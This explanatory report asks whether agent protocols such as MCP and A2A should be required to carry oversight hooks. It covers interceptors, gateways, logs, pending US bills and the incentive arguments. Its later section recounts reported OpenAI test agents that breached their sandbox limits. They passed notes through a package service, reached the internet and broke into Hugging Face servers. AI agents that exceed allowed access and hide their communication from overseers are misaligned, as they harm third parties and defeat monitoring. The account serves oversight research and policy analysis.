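# Should AI agent protocols be required to include monitoring hooks?

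## What is an oversight hook in an agent protocol?

An AI agent is a model that takes actions to complete a task, such as looking up a record, sending an email or making a payment. To act, it has to exchange messages with other software, and agent protocols are the shared formats for those messages. An oversight hook is a defined point in a protocol where a third component, separate from the sender and the receiver, can read, check, change or stop a message. Requiring hooks could let people catch an agent's mistakes or misconduct before the damage happens, but a standard access point in every system might be just as useful to intruders and overreaching governments.

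### Tool calls, MCP and A2A

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that text into action, usually through a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The model produces the function's name and the values to run it with. The software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop may repeat many times during a long task.

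The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the loop between an agent and its tools. Its use has grown quickly: Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the MCP development kits at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. (Automated systems download the same kit again and again, so this is a poor count of users, but it does suggest that a change to MCP would reach a great deal of software.)

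The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes MCP as having a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that holds the conversation, connects to the model and enforces permissions. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server offers tools, and it may run on the same machine or remotely at another company. By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This protects privacy, but it also means that a monitor attached to a single server captures only part of what the agent is doing. The full history stays with the host.

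Agent2Agent (A2A) covers the case where an agent hands work to another agent. Google published it in April 2025. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, the specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. A2A standardises four objects:

- an agent card, which is a file stating what an agent can do and how to reach it
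- a task, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed"
- a message
- an artifact, meaning whatever the task produced

A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so an agent that delegates a task has no access to the other's tools, memory, model or plan. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) assigns tool access to MCP and coordination between peers to A2A. Many systems use both, since an agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call its own tools over MCP to complete it.

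### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a customer support agent. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that runs an agent for its own purposes, and its support software is the host. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. One of the host's clients connects to a server for the order records, and another connects to a payment company's server. The message formats below follow the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

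1. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The server returns a name, a description and a definition of the expected inputs for each one, and the host passes these to the model. A hook on this exchange could hide the refund tool from agents that have no business using it, or raise an alarm when a tool's description changes overnight.
2. The model reads the complaint and selects the tool that looks up orders. This happens inside the host, before any MCP message exists, so a hook at this point would have to be part of the host's own software.
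3. The client sends the tool call, with the order number, and the server returns the record: one kettle, $60, delivered on Tuesday. A hook on the result could remove the customer's card details before the model reads them. It could also look for prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a record in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction.
4. The model requests the refund, and the client prepares a call with the tool's name, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. A hook here could compare the amount with the order, apply a spending limit, or hold the call until a member of staff approves it.
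5. The payment server may reply that it needs something more, perhaps a reason for the refund. The client then sends the call again with the answer attached. A hook that approved the first call has to check the second one as well, because the contents may differ.
6. The server makes the payment and returns a result, and the model tells the customer. A hook on this last result can record what happened or alert someone, but the money has gone.

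The check in step 4 could sit in any of three places, and the choice affects what information it can use and which agents it covers. A check in the host can use the whole conversation, so it could detect that the customer never asked for a refund. A check at the payment server covers every caller, including agents unknown to the shop, but it can use only the information in the call. The shop can also put a gateway between the two. A gateway is a server that an organisation routes its agents' traffic through in order to control and record it, so the shop can use one to apply the same rule to all its agents at once.

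Gateways are already common. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) surveyed twelve MCP intermediaries early in 2026 and found that no two could replace each other without changes to the client or server configuration. The survey used a convenience sample, and the paper is an individual's draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, has not adopted. An organization that changes its gateway today may have to rebuild its checks, which is a practical reason for a standard hook whether or not the law should require one.

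Gaikwad also separates two depths of inspection. A shallow intermediary reads only the headers, the labels on the outside of a web request. A deep one opens the body and can read and alter everything, which takes more computing and adds delay. This roughly follows the older distinction between metadata (who sent a message, to whom, when and of what type) and content (what the message says). MCP lets a server's developer shift the boundary by marking chosen inputs, which the client then copies into the headers, where a gateway can read them without opening the body. The payment company might mark the currency this way, but it should not mark the card number. The MCP specification warns developers against exposing sensitive values like that.

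A gateway can't read the headers or body of messages that are encrypted end to end between client and server. To inspect them, a component on the path has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, and the client has to trust that component's certificate. If the client and server run on the same machine and pass messages directly, there is no network path on which to put a gateway.

Suppose the payment company offers a billing agent instead of a refund tool. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives nearly the same example, in which a customer service agent delegates a complicated billing query to a specialist. The shop's agent fetches the billing agent's card, sends a message about the kettle, follows the task through its states and collects the artifact at the end. Hooks could sit on the outgoing message, each status update and the artifact. The shop cannot put a hook on the billing agent's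 tool calls, because those run inside the payment company and A2A does not describe them. The outgoing message may also be a plain sentence asking for the complaint to be settled, in which case a hook enforcing a spending limit would have no amount to check.

### Logs, taps, gates and remote access

People often use "monitoring" for four quite different things. Suppose the agent in the example makes an error and requests a refund of $6,000.

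A log is a record that software writes after an event, so it cannot prevent that event. The shop's accountant finds the error at the end of the week and can use the log to trace which agent made it and on whose authority. The log is good evidence if its entries are complete and nobody can alter them.

A hook that copies traffic sends a monitor a duplicate of each message as it passes. If a shop's agent issues a refund, staff may learn of it within seconds and may be able to stop the next one, but the original message goes through regardless. The main advantage of copying is that a fault in the monitor need not disrupt the shop's business.

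A hook that can block or rewrite messages sits between the agent and the payment server, which receives nothing until the check is complete. Such a hook could have refused the $6,000 payment or reduced it to $60. A draft extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls these hooks interceptors, and MCP's *Interceptors Charter* divides them into validators, which return pass or fail, and mutators, which rewrite the message. The drawback is that the system depends on the hook. Someone has to decide whether traffic continues (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed) when the hook breaks, and whoever controls the hook can change what the agent does.

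Remote access for an outside authority means that a regulator, a police force or an intelligence agency can read or halt the shop's agent traffic from its own premises. Who controls a hook is separate from whether it can block traffic or only copy it. A law could require blocking hooks in every agent system without giving the government a connection to any of them, or it could give an agency a live feed from hooks that only copy. Much of the disagreement over mandates arises because one side pictures a shop checking its own refunds and the other pictures government access to every shop's traffic.

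### Three choices that define a proposal

Any proposal for a hook must specify who may read the traffic. The narrowest option is to allow only the deployer. Broader options add an independent auditor, a regulator with a legal order, or an agency with standing access. The company that supplies the monitoring software may also be able to read the traffic in practice, if the software sends messages to the company's servers for analysis.

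The hook's specification also has to state whether the hook is passive or active. A passive hook copies messages, while an active one can stop or alter them. Passive hooks mainly put confidentiality at risk. Active hooks add the danger that someone who takes one over could increase a refund or redirect it to another account.

The remaining choice is whether the hook is always on or switched on by order. A hook that works only under a court order collects far less data. But somebody has to build and install it beforehand, so every copy of the software has the capability, including copies that no court order ever covers.

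Familiar arrangements differ in who reads, whether they are active or passive, and whether they are always on or work by order. The deployer reads what passes through a shop's own gateway, which is active and always on. The police listen to a traditional telephone wiretap, which is passive and works by order. An official power to halt a dangerous system is active and works by order, and it may not involve reading anything.

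### What "required" could mean

Laws put duties on people and organisations, but a protocol is a document. A requirement that protocols include hooks therefore has to apply to particular people or organisations, and it could take at least four forms.

The most literal way to require a hook is through a clause in the protocol standard. MCP's maintainers decide what its specification requires, and they already distinguish "must" from "should". A server must validate the inputs to its tools. A client should log tool usage for audit, and a human should be able to refuse a tool call. The maintainers could change a "should" to a "must" without legislation. A developer who ignores the clause can lose the right to claim conformance but won't be fined. A statute could add a penalty by requiring companies to use a conforming version.

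A duty on developers would apply to the companies that build models or agent software. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose such a duty, although it concerns models rather than messages. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A similar duty for hooks would reach many deployers through a few suppliers, but it would be hard to apply to open-source software, which anyone can modify to remove the hook.

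If the duty fell on deployers, the shop itself would have to run its agents through a working hook and perhaps keep an audit log, a record of what an agent did and by whose authority. Deployers know which actions are dangerous in their own business, so they can write sensible checks. But there are very many deployers, and a small shop would probably buy whatever its software supplier offered.

The mildest form of requirement is a procurement rule, under which a government buys only from companies that meet a standard. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the US House introduced in September 2026, relies on this method. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that it would press federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work. Procurement rules can also affect products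 sold outside government, because a supplier may not want to maintain separate products for public and private buyers.

### The comparison with wiretaps

Lawful intercept is a capability built into a communications network so that authorities with legal authorisation can tap it. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to have that capability ready. Telephone law is a useful comparison for agent protocols because it offers three decades of experience with governments requiring a standing point of access in shared communications systems, including what it cost and who else got in. Under wiretap law, however, the state always reads the intercepted communications, while a hook mandate could let only the deployer read what the hook collects. The telephone experience is therefore most relevant to proposals that give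 outsiders access. For deployer-only hooks, it mainly helps in assessing whether an intruder could take them over.

### Has anyone proposed this mandate?

No bill in the US Congress appears to have proposed legally requiring agent protocols to include standard monitoring hooks. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards and guidance within a year of the bill becoming law. According to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents in real time, and allow, deny or revoke their access and actions at any time. Sabin's account also includes tamper-proof logs.

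An active hook provides real-time monitoring with the power to deny an action. But as its sponsors describe it, the bill sets out what organisations should be able to do and leaves open where in the software they do it. A gateway or a monitor inside the host might be enough, with no change to MCP or A2A. Some of the bill's backers seem to have a different aim. Infoblox, a network security company, praised it for encouraging ways to discover agents through the domain name system, the internet's existing address book. This would help a company find an agent without reading its traffic.

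The other bills are further from an oversight hook. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Sabin reported, the Department of Homeland Security could order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it judged too dangerous. This would let an outside authority intervene, but on whole models rather than single messages. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, and CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes his plan for a federal registry of trusted agents. Vetting and registration would both happen before an agent sends anything. In early September, Sabin noted that AI bills had made little headway in that session of Congress.

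The mandate therefore combines ideas from related proposals. Real-time monitoring and the power to deny an action come from the Stop Rogue AI Act, the technical form comes from the MCP interceptor draft, and the precedent for a legal requirement comes from telephone law.

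## How much monitoring do agent protocols already support?

MCP already makes a good deal of information available to a gateway, but it doesn't require anyone to read it. The 28 July 2026 specification puts the name of each operation outside the message body and standardizes the names of the identifiers that link the steps of a task. The interceptor extension would let a third component stop or rewrite a message, but it is still an experimental draft.

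### From sessions to self-contained requests

Before July, a client had to open a session before calling a tool on a remote server. The client sent its name, protocol version and capabilities, and the server returned a session ID for the client to attach to every later request. A gateway that handled only some of those requests might never receive the opening exchange.

The new version of the Model Context Protocol no longer has an opening exchange or a session. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities, and clients should also identify themselves in each one. The maintainers made the change mostly to help servers scale. Developers had asked for it because it lets any copy of a server answer any request, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The change also makes monitoring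 easier, because a monitor can now assess a request without having followed the connection from the start.

Monitors also lost the session number, a ready-made way to group the calls of one conversation, so a gateway now has to group them by other means. One option is to use handles. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can issue an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary input. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, this often works better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and reason about it. A monitor that reads message bodies can see the identifier too, and can use it to group calls.

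### What a gateway can read in one request

Here is the refund call for the cracked kettle in the new format, with a made-up tool and order number. The headers follow Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the part of the specification that covers remote connections.

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
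MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Mcp-Param-AmountCents: 6000

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "K-1042",
      "amount_cents": 6000,
      "reason": "Kettle arrived cracked"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
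      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "shop-support", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent":
        "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Everything above the blank line is a header, and everything below it is the body.

| Part of the request | What a gateway can learn | Catch |
|---|---|---|
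| Authorization | Whose credentials the caller holds | Several agents may share one key |
| MCP-Protocol-Version | Which version's rules apply | The client could misstate it |
| Mcp-Method | This is a tool call, and not, say, a request for the list of tools | None if the server checks it against the body |
| Mcp-Name | The tool is the one that issues refunds | A name can be misleading |
| Mcp-Param-AmountCents | The refund is for $60 | Appears only if the payment company marked this input |
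| Arguments | The order, the amount and the reason | The gateway has to open the body |
| Client information | What the calling software calls itself | The client writes this itself |
| Trace identifier | Which task the call belongs to | Also in the body |

A gateway that reads only the headers could bar one agent from issuing refunds, or limit how many it issues in an hour. If the payment company has marked the amount for inclusion in the headers, the gateway could refuse refunds above $200. It could not check the amount against the order, because the order number is in the body.

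The amount is in cents because the specification doesn't let a server's developer mark inputs that accept decimals for copying into headers. Developers can mark text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The payment company decides whether to mark the amount, and if it doesn't, the shop has to open message bodies to enforce a spending limit.

Copying information into headers lets a client name a harmless lookup in the header and the refund tool in the body. The gateway would then allow the request as a lookup, and the server would issue the refund. The specification therefore requires any server that reads the body to compare the two and reject the request if they differ. The payment company's server has to make this comparison, because a gateway that never opens the body cannot. Older versions of MCP had no such rule, so the specification advises gateways that enforce policy from these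 headers to reject requests under older versions. Gateways also have to decode tool names that contain unusual characters, or a rule that blocks a tool by name may miss it.

A monitor that checks only tool calls and their immediate results will miss changes to tool descriptions and results that arrive later. Servers now specify how long clients may reuse a list of tools, so a check for changed descriptions runs only when the client fetches the list again. The Tasks extension, for long jobs, lets a server answer a tool call with a handle and deliver the result when the client later requests it. A check on the first answer would find only the handle.

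The headers are also missing when the server runs on the same machine as the client, because the two exchange messages without the web format. In its roadmap, updated on 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026) set out plans to use one format for both cases. If that happens, a monitor on a local connection could read the same headers as a gateway.

### Traces in, Logging out

The July version also specifies the names of three tracing fields: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. These come from a web standard for following one piece of work through many systems. In the refund call, `traceparent` includes a long identifier for the whole task and a shorter one for the current step. If the shop's agent looks up the order and then requests the refund, both calls can carry the same long identifier, so the accountant can later find both.

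Several development kits already passed trace identifiers along, but the names weren't standardized, so one company's gateway might not find the identifiers sent by another company's client. With fixed names, a trace can follow a call from the host through the client and server to whatever systems the server uses. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source tools for collecting this kind of data, can then display the whole path as a tree.

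A trace helps people find records, but it doesn't ensure that those records are complete or accurate. MCP documents the trace fields as a convention, so a request without them is still valid. The payment company can also keep its part of the trace private, in which case the shop's view of the trace ends where the payment company's systems begin.

The same release deprecated MCP's Logging feature, which let a server send the client messages about its own operation, such as a warning that a payment was slow. Under the new version, a server may send these messages only if the request asked for them. Logging was never an audit log, because the server being monitored chose what to report and the client could ignore it.

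Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* says Logging was deprecated because mature tools already did the job better, and because the feature added work for everyone who built a client or server while providing little value. It recommends that developers write logs to standard error in local programs or use OpenTelemetry. The protocol's *Deprecated features* page for users of the official Python SDK notes that nothing in the protocol replaces Logging.

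Existing software can keep using it for now. The maintainers could remove it in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, according to their registry of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project now plans releases every March and September, so the earliest removal date is probably September 2027. Removal would also need a separate proposal.

MCP had a built-in feature for reporting events, but its maintainers decided that general-purpose tools outside the protocol should do the reporting. This makes a mandate in the protocol itself a little harder to imagine, because requiring MCP to produce its own audit log would reverse that decision. If the rule instead required deployers to keep logs, they could use the outside tools.

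### Identity and human approval

A record of a refund is much less useful if nobody can tell which agent requested it. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that every request carries the caller's identity in the Authorization header, so a gateway can apply rules to it. But the header identifies the agent only if the credentials in it do. The November roadmap acknowledges that MCP's authorisation rules assume a person will give consent in a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who isn't there. Many servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. A working group is forming to give agents their own identities and to let an agent pass narrower authority to any sub-agent it creates.

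Larger organisations can already use an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. A company's staff usually log in to all their work software through a single identity system. The extension makes that system part of how an MCP client gets permission to use a server, so the company can set the policy centrally. The shop could use it to block its support agents from the payment server entirely. But the extension does not examine an agent's requests once the agent has permission, so a mistaken refund of $6,000 would be no easier to catch.

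When a server replies to a call by asking for more information, it can also use the pause to have a person approve the action. Servers may ask only while handling a client's request, so every question traces back to something a user or agent started. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the release announcement that the company's tools would use this to confirm actions such as a query that deletes data.

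However, the server decides when to ask, and it relies on the client to pass the question to a human. A host could let the model answer instead. The roadmap mentions a way to prove that a person is present, but only as a topic under discussion. If the shop wants its own staff to approve large refunds regardless of the payment company's policy, it needs a check on its own side.

### What the interceptor draft would standardise

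Companies can already build such checks, and many have. Model Context Protocol's *Extensions* describes how the developer of a Python server can wrap extra code around every tool call. But each product has its own way of attaching a check, and Gaikwad observes that no specification defines how gateways between agents and tools must behave. A company with five checks and four gateways may have to write a version of each check for each gateway, twenty in all. With a shared interface, it would need only nine connections, one for each check and each gateway.

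The interceptor draft proposes that interface. A client requests a list of interceptors from an MCP server, much as it requests a list of tools, and then sends each interceptor the messages to inspect. The model chooses when to use a tool, but the software around the model runs an interceptor every time a matching message passes.

Degiorgio and Chan (2026), an engineer and a product manager at the financial data company Bloomberg, presented *Interceptors for MCP* at a developers' conference in April. It defines a validator as V: (P; T) → D and a mutator as M: (P; T) → P′, where P is the payload (the contents of the message), T is the target (which messages the interceptor applies to), D is the validator's decision, and P′ is the changed payload. One example validator blocks a message containing a social security number, though a mutator could remove the number instead. Another validator rejects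 an answer if its citation doesn't exist. Mutators can also add material. In one example, an interceptor adds recent news and earnings dates to a question about a company's shares. Requiring this interface would therefore help companies improve their products as well as police them, which might make them more willing to adopt it.

Each interceptor has a few settings. Kurt Degiorgio set out their current form when he revised the draft in April (*Updated SEP*, 2026).

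- The hook names the events that trigger the interceptor, such as a tool call, and the phase, which is the request, the response or both. A wildcard can cover every event.
- The mode is either "enforce" or "audit". In enforce mode, a validator can block the message and a mutator's changes take effect. In audit mode, a validator records its verdict and lets the message through, while a mutator works out its changes without applying them.
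- The failOpen setting decides what happens if the interceptor crashes or takes too long. The default is false, which means that the message stops.

Audit mode caused some disagreement. The original draft had a third type of interceptor that only observed. Degiorgio removed it, partly because OpenTelemetry already covers observation. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank, another of the draft's developers, wanted to keep it. Pedersen found it strange to have a "validator" whose result doesn't matter, and thought the change would make it harder to control when observers run. Degiorgio replied that a company can try a check in audit mode, learn what it would have blocked, and switch it to enforce mode by changing one field.

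### One tool call through three interceptors

Suppose the shop attaches three interceptors to its agent's tool calls.

| Interceptor | Type | Phase | Mode | failOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redactor, which removes phone numbers | Mutator | Both | Enforce | False |
| Spending limit of $200 | Validator | Request | Enforce | False |
| Recorder | Validator | Both | Audit | True |

The agent has misread the order and asks for a refund of $6,000. It has also copied the customer's phone number into the reason.

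1. The client's software selects the interceptors whose event and phase match. All three do.
2. The message is about to leave the shop, so mutators run before validators. The redactor removes the phone number and returns the changed call. If there were several mutators, they would run one after another in order of priority.
3. The spending limit and the recorder receive the redacted call at the same time. The spending limit returns a fail. The recorder makes an entry, but in audit mode it has no power to block.
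4. One enforcing validator has failed, so the client doesn't send the call. The payment server never hears about the $6,000. The host can tell the model what went wrong, and the model tries again with $60.
5. The corrected call passes through the same chain and goes out. When the reply arrives, the order reverses. The recorder handles the reply as it came in, and only then does the redactor clean it up for the model.

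The order depends on the trust boundary, the line between systems the shop controls and systems it doesn't. Validators always check a message in the form in which it crosses that boundary. If the spending-limit check ran before the mutators, a faulty mutator could then change the approved amount.

In this order, the recorder gets the outgoing call only after the redactor has altered it, so the log does not show what the model originally wrote. That is good for the customer's privacy, but an investigator might need the original. The shop could capture it by adding a mutator that runs in audit mode before the redactor, although this is a roundabout way to keep a record and rather supports Pedersen's complaint.

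Under these failOpen settings, a crash in the spending limit stops refunds until someone repairs it, while a crash in the recorder lets refunds continue unrecorded. The draft's own example audit logger also fails open, although the default is to fail closed. A shop will often prefer losing some records to stopping business, but a regulator who requires complete logs might not.

### The deployer decides whether the chain runs

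The original draft defined running a chain of interceptors as an operation in MCP itself. The April revision turned it into a convenience that development kits can provide. The client's software collects the interceptors from one or more servers, sorts them, runs them and combines the results. Whoever runs the client therefore decides which checks apply, which can block, and what happens when they fail.

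According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, every extension is off until a developer turns it on, and a development kit can conform fully to MCP without supporting any. A development team could therefore leave out interceptors and still follow the specification.

The payment company could require its customers' clients to support interceptors, because MCP lets a server refuse clients that lack an extension it considers mandatory. But a client shows support by listing the extension in its requests, which indicates that it can run interceptors but doesn't prove that it ran any on this refund. A law requiring clients to support interceptors would have the same gap unless it also provided a way to check whether they ran.

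An interceptor can run inside the shop's own program, beside it on the same machine, or as a remote service. Like any outside monitoring supplier, the operator of a remote interceptor can read the shop's messages and becomes a possible target for attackers.

### Where the draft stands in December 2026

The proposal began in November 2025 as SEP-1763 (a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the document used to propose changes to MCP). Its main sponsors come from finance. MCP's charter for the working group, dated 21 April 2026, named four leads: Sambhav Kothari, Kurt Degiorgio and Uk-Jae Jeong of Bloomberg, and Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank. Ola Hungerford of the retailer Nordstrom had become a fifth lead by July.

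The group's charter calls for an accepted proposal, working code for at least two of MCP's main development kits, and a common program that companies can run beside their servers. It covers tool calls and requests for data, and allows for events outside MCP, such as the model's own completions. It excludes the internal hooks of particular hosts, such as the coding agent Claude Code. So the draft might give a host a standard way to submit the model's choices for checking, but the host's developer would still have to build the hook that submits them.

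A day after the charter, the original proposal was closed in favour of a rewritten version, SEP-2624. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), from an outside project that makes a monitoring component for MCP, gives the clearest account of the change. It listed the new version as open on 1 May and warned that it was still changing. Some working code exists, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026), the documentation for the Go version, includes an example that rejects calls to a tool named "dangerous_tool". At the end of April, the developers had to bundle their own modified copy of the official Go kit because the official one lacked the necessary operations.

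The draft does not seem to have come much closer to adoption since. Model Context Protocol's late November list of accepted and final proposals did not include interceptors. The extensions page still gives the interceptor code as an example of experimental work, the lowest of three stages, at which anything may change at any time. To reach the beta stage, the group needs an accepted proposal and a working version in an official kit. A stable extension needs two independent implementations that work together, one for clients and one for servers.

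The November roadmap doesn't mention interceptors in any of its five priority areas, and proposals outside those areas wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, with most changes frozen by mid-January, so interceptors are unlikely to become part of the core protocol in that release. The maintainers could still promote the extension later. That would make it core behaviour for every request under the new version, a large step towards a requirement, though the effect on deployers would depend on how many of its provisions the final text made mandatory.

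### When one agent delegates to another

A shop can monitor much less with A2A. When the shop's agent passes the kettle complaint to the payment company's billing agent, a gateway between them can record that the billing agent accepted the task and later marked it as complete, but not the steps in between, which happen inside the payment company.

This lets the two companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work. The billing agent may use confidential fraud rules or other customers' records, which the payment company would not want every client to inspect.

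The payment company can still attach MCP interceptors to the billing agent's own tool calls, and its spending limit might then catch an error that the shop's gateway missed. But the shop would not control that limit and might never learn that it existed. During the refund, each company would monitor only its own part of the process. If both passed along the same trace identifier, investigators with access to both sets of records could reconstruct the whole refund afterwards.

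## What would a required hook add to oversight?

Supporters of a mandate expect a common hook to make agents' mistakes quicker to find, easier to trace and possible to stop, including for people who never chose to deal with an agent. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 make a strong case for checking an agent's actions before they happen, but a much weaker one for putting the check in the protocol.

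### What supporters expect

Suppose the shop that refunds kettles buys a second agent, from another supplier, to handle its stock. If one agent logs a code for each action and the other logs a paragraph of text, the shop's accountant can't easily tell whether both are making the same kind of mistake. A common hook would produce the same fields for both. This would matter even more to someone comparing many companies, such as an insurer setting premiums or a regulator checking whether a new model is causing trouble at many of them at once.

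A common hook could also speed up detection, because a live monitor doesn't depend on somebody thinking to read the logs. If the monitor can block actions, the hook gives staff one way to stop any of the shop's agents, so they don't have to learn each supplier's controls during an emergency.

Attribution mostly benefits outsiders. A company that receives a strange order from an agent will want to know who runs the agent and on whose authority it acted, but the credentials in an MCP request may mean nothing to anyone outside the system. A mandate could require each record to name a responsible person or organisation.

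With a shared interface, developers would also no longer have to adapt each check to every agent product. A small company could then sell one good check to users of any of these products.

None of this needs a law if companies adopt a standard voluntarily. The case for compulsion depends on their having too little reason to.

### Why companies may buy too little monitoring

A shop will pay for a check that stops a mistaken $6,000 refund because the shop would bear the loss. Bloomberg and Saxo Bank, whose staff lead the work on interceptors, probably have similar reasons, since an agent that leaks a client's file or misquotes a price could cost a financial company a lot of money. Companies will probably adopt much of this kind of monitoring without a mandate.

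It may supply much less where the harm falls on someone else. Let c be the yearly cost of a monitor and Δp the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident. Let D be what the accident would cost the deployer and E what it would cost everyone else. A deployer that considers only its own money buys the monitor if

c < Δp × D

but the monitor is worth having overall if

c < Δp × (D + E).

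Suppose a monitor costs $2,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the deployer $50,000 and outsiders $400,000. The monitor is worth $500 a year to the deployer and $4,500 a year to the deployer and outsiders together. The deployer sensibly declines to buy it, which leaves the whole group $2,500 a year worse off than if it had.

Courts can close this gap by making the deployer pay for outsiders' losses. But before suing, a victim has to notice the harm and find out who caused it. Both may depend on records that the deployer had little reason to keep, so poor records can protect the deployer from having to pay.

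Another problem with labels that identify agents is that they are useful only when many websites and companies recognise them. The first company to label its agents gains little, and it may lose out if some websites block them. A law could get companies and websites to adopt labels at the same time.

Opponents can fairly reply that the argument from external harm supports holding someone responsible for the harm, but doesn't justify requiring a particular technical design. Lawmakers could require deployers to carry insurance, or hold them strictly liable, and let them choose their own monitors. The argument also applies to the hook itself, because if an intruder used it to read customers' messages, much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

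### The idea before the protocols

Much of the case for common monitoring predates MCP. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., January 2024), published ten months before Anthropic released MCP, defines visibility as information about who uses agents, where, how and why. It examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and describes versions of each that range from light to intrusive. It also considers whether suppliers of computing or software could help provide visibility into agents that people run on their own hardware, where no large provider can watch. The paper warns about privacy and about the power such information could give to whoever holds it, which are still the main worries about a mandate.

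A year later, Chan and colleagues (2025) widened the proposal in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They defined agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that mediate what agents do in the world. It would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. An oversight hook is close to what they called an oversight layer, which combines a monitor that detects when someone should intervene with a way for them to do so. They also proposed rollbacks, which would undo an agent's action. With a rollback, the shop could recover a mistaken refund after the money had gone.

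The 2025 paper explains that better-trained models would not be enough, because even a perfectly behaved agent can't, by itself, prove to a stranger who is responsible for it. But both papers were design proposals, written when there were few serious incidents to test them against.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

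OpenAI had not allowed these agents to reach the internet or communicate with each other. They did both through an internal service that supplies software packages, where they left notes for one another. A hook on A2A would have recorded none of this because the agents improvised their own channel, which is a general problem for protocol hooks.

A hook on the agents' commands would have captured more information, because each agent acted by sending commands to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. If those commands had travelled over MCP, an interceptor could have recorded them all and blocked the dangerous ones. After the incident, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. A second monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

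That second result is impressive, but it may overstate how well the monitor works, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. It also doesn't transfer easily to a protocol hook, because the model's reasoning stays with the host. OpenAI was already using monitors of this kind on much of its other work but had not switched them on for these tests.

OpenAI also had early warnings. One of its teams noticed the notes and the internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came eight days later, on 19 July.

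A faster monitor might only have produced another alert for someone to dismiss. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A blocking hook would go further, because it needs no decision from tired staff. But OpenAI could install one in its own software without changing a protocol.

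Attributing the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI took several days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July, according to programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

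A standard agent identifier probably wouldn't have closed this gap, since the agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to present their own. OpenAI made the connection through its own investigation. Common logs might have helped by letting Hugging Face ask several AI companies to search for the same pattern of activity.

### The organisations that Anthropic's models breached

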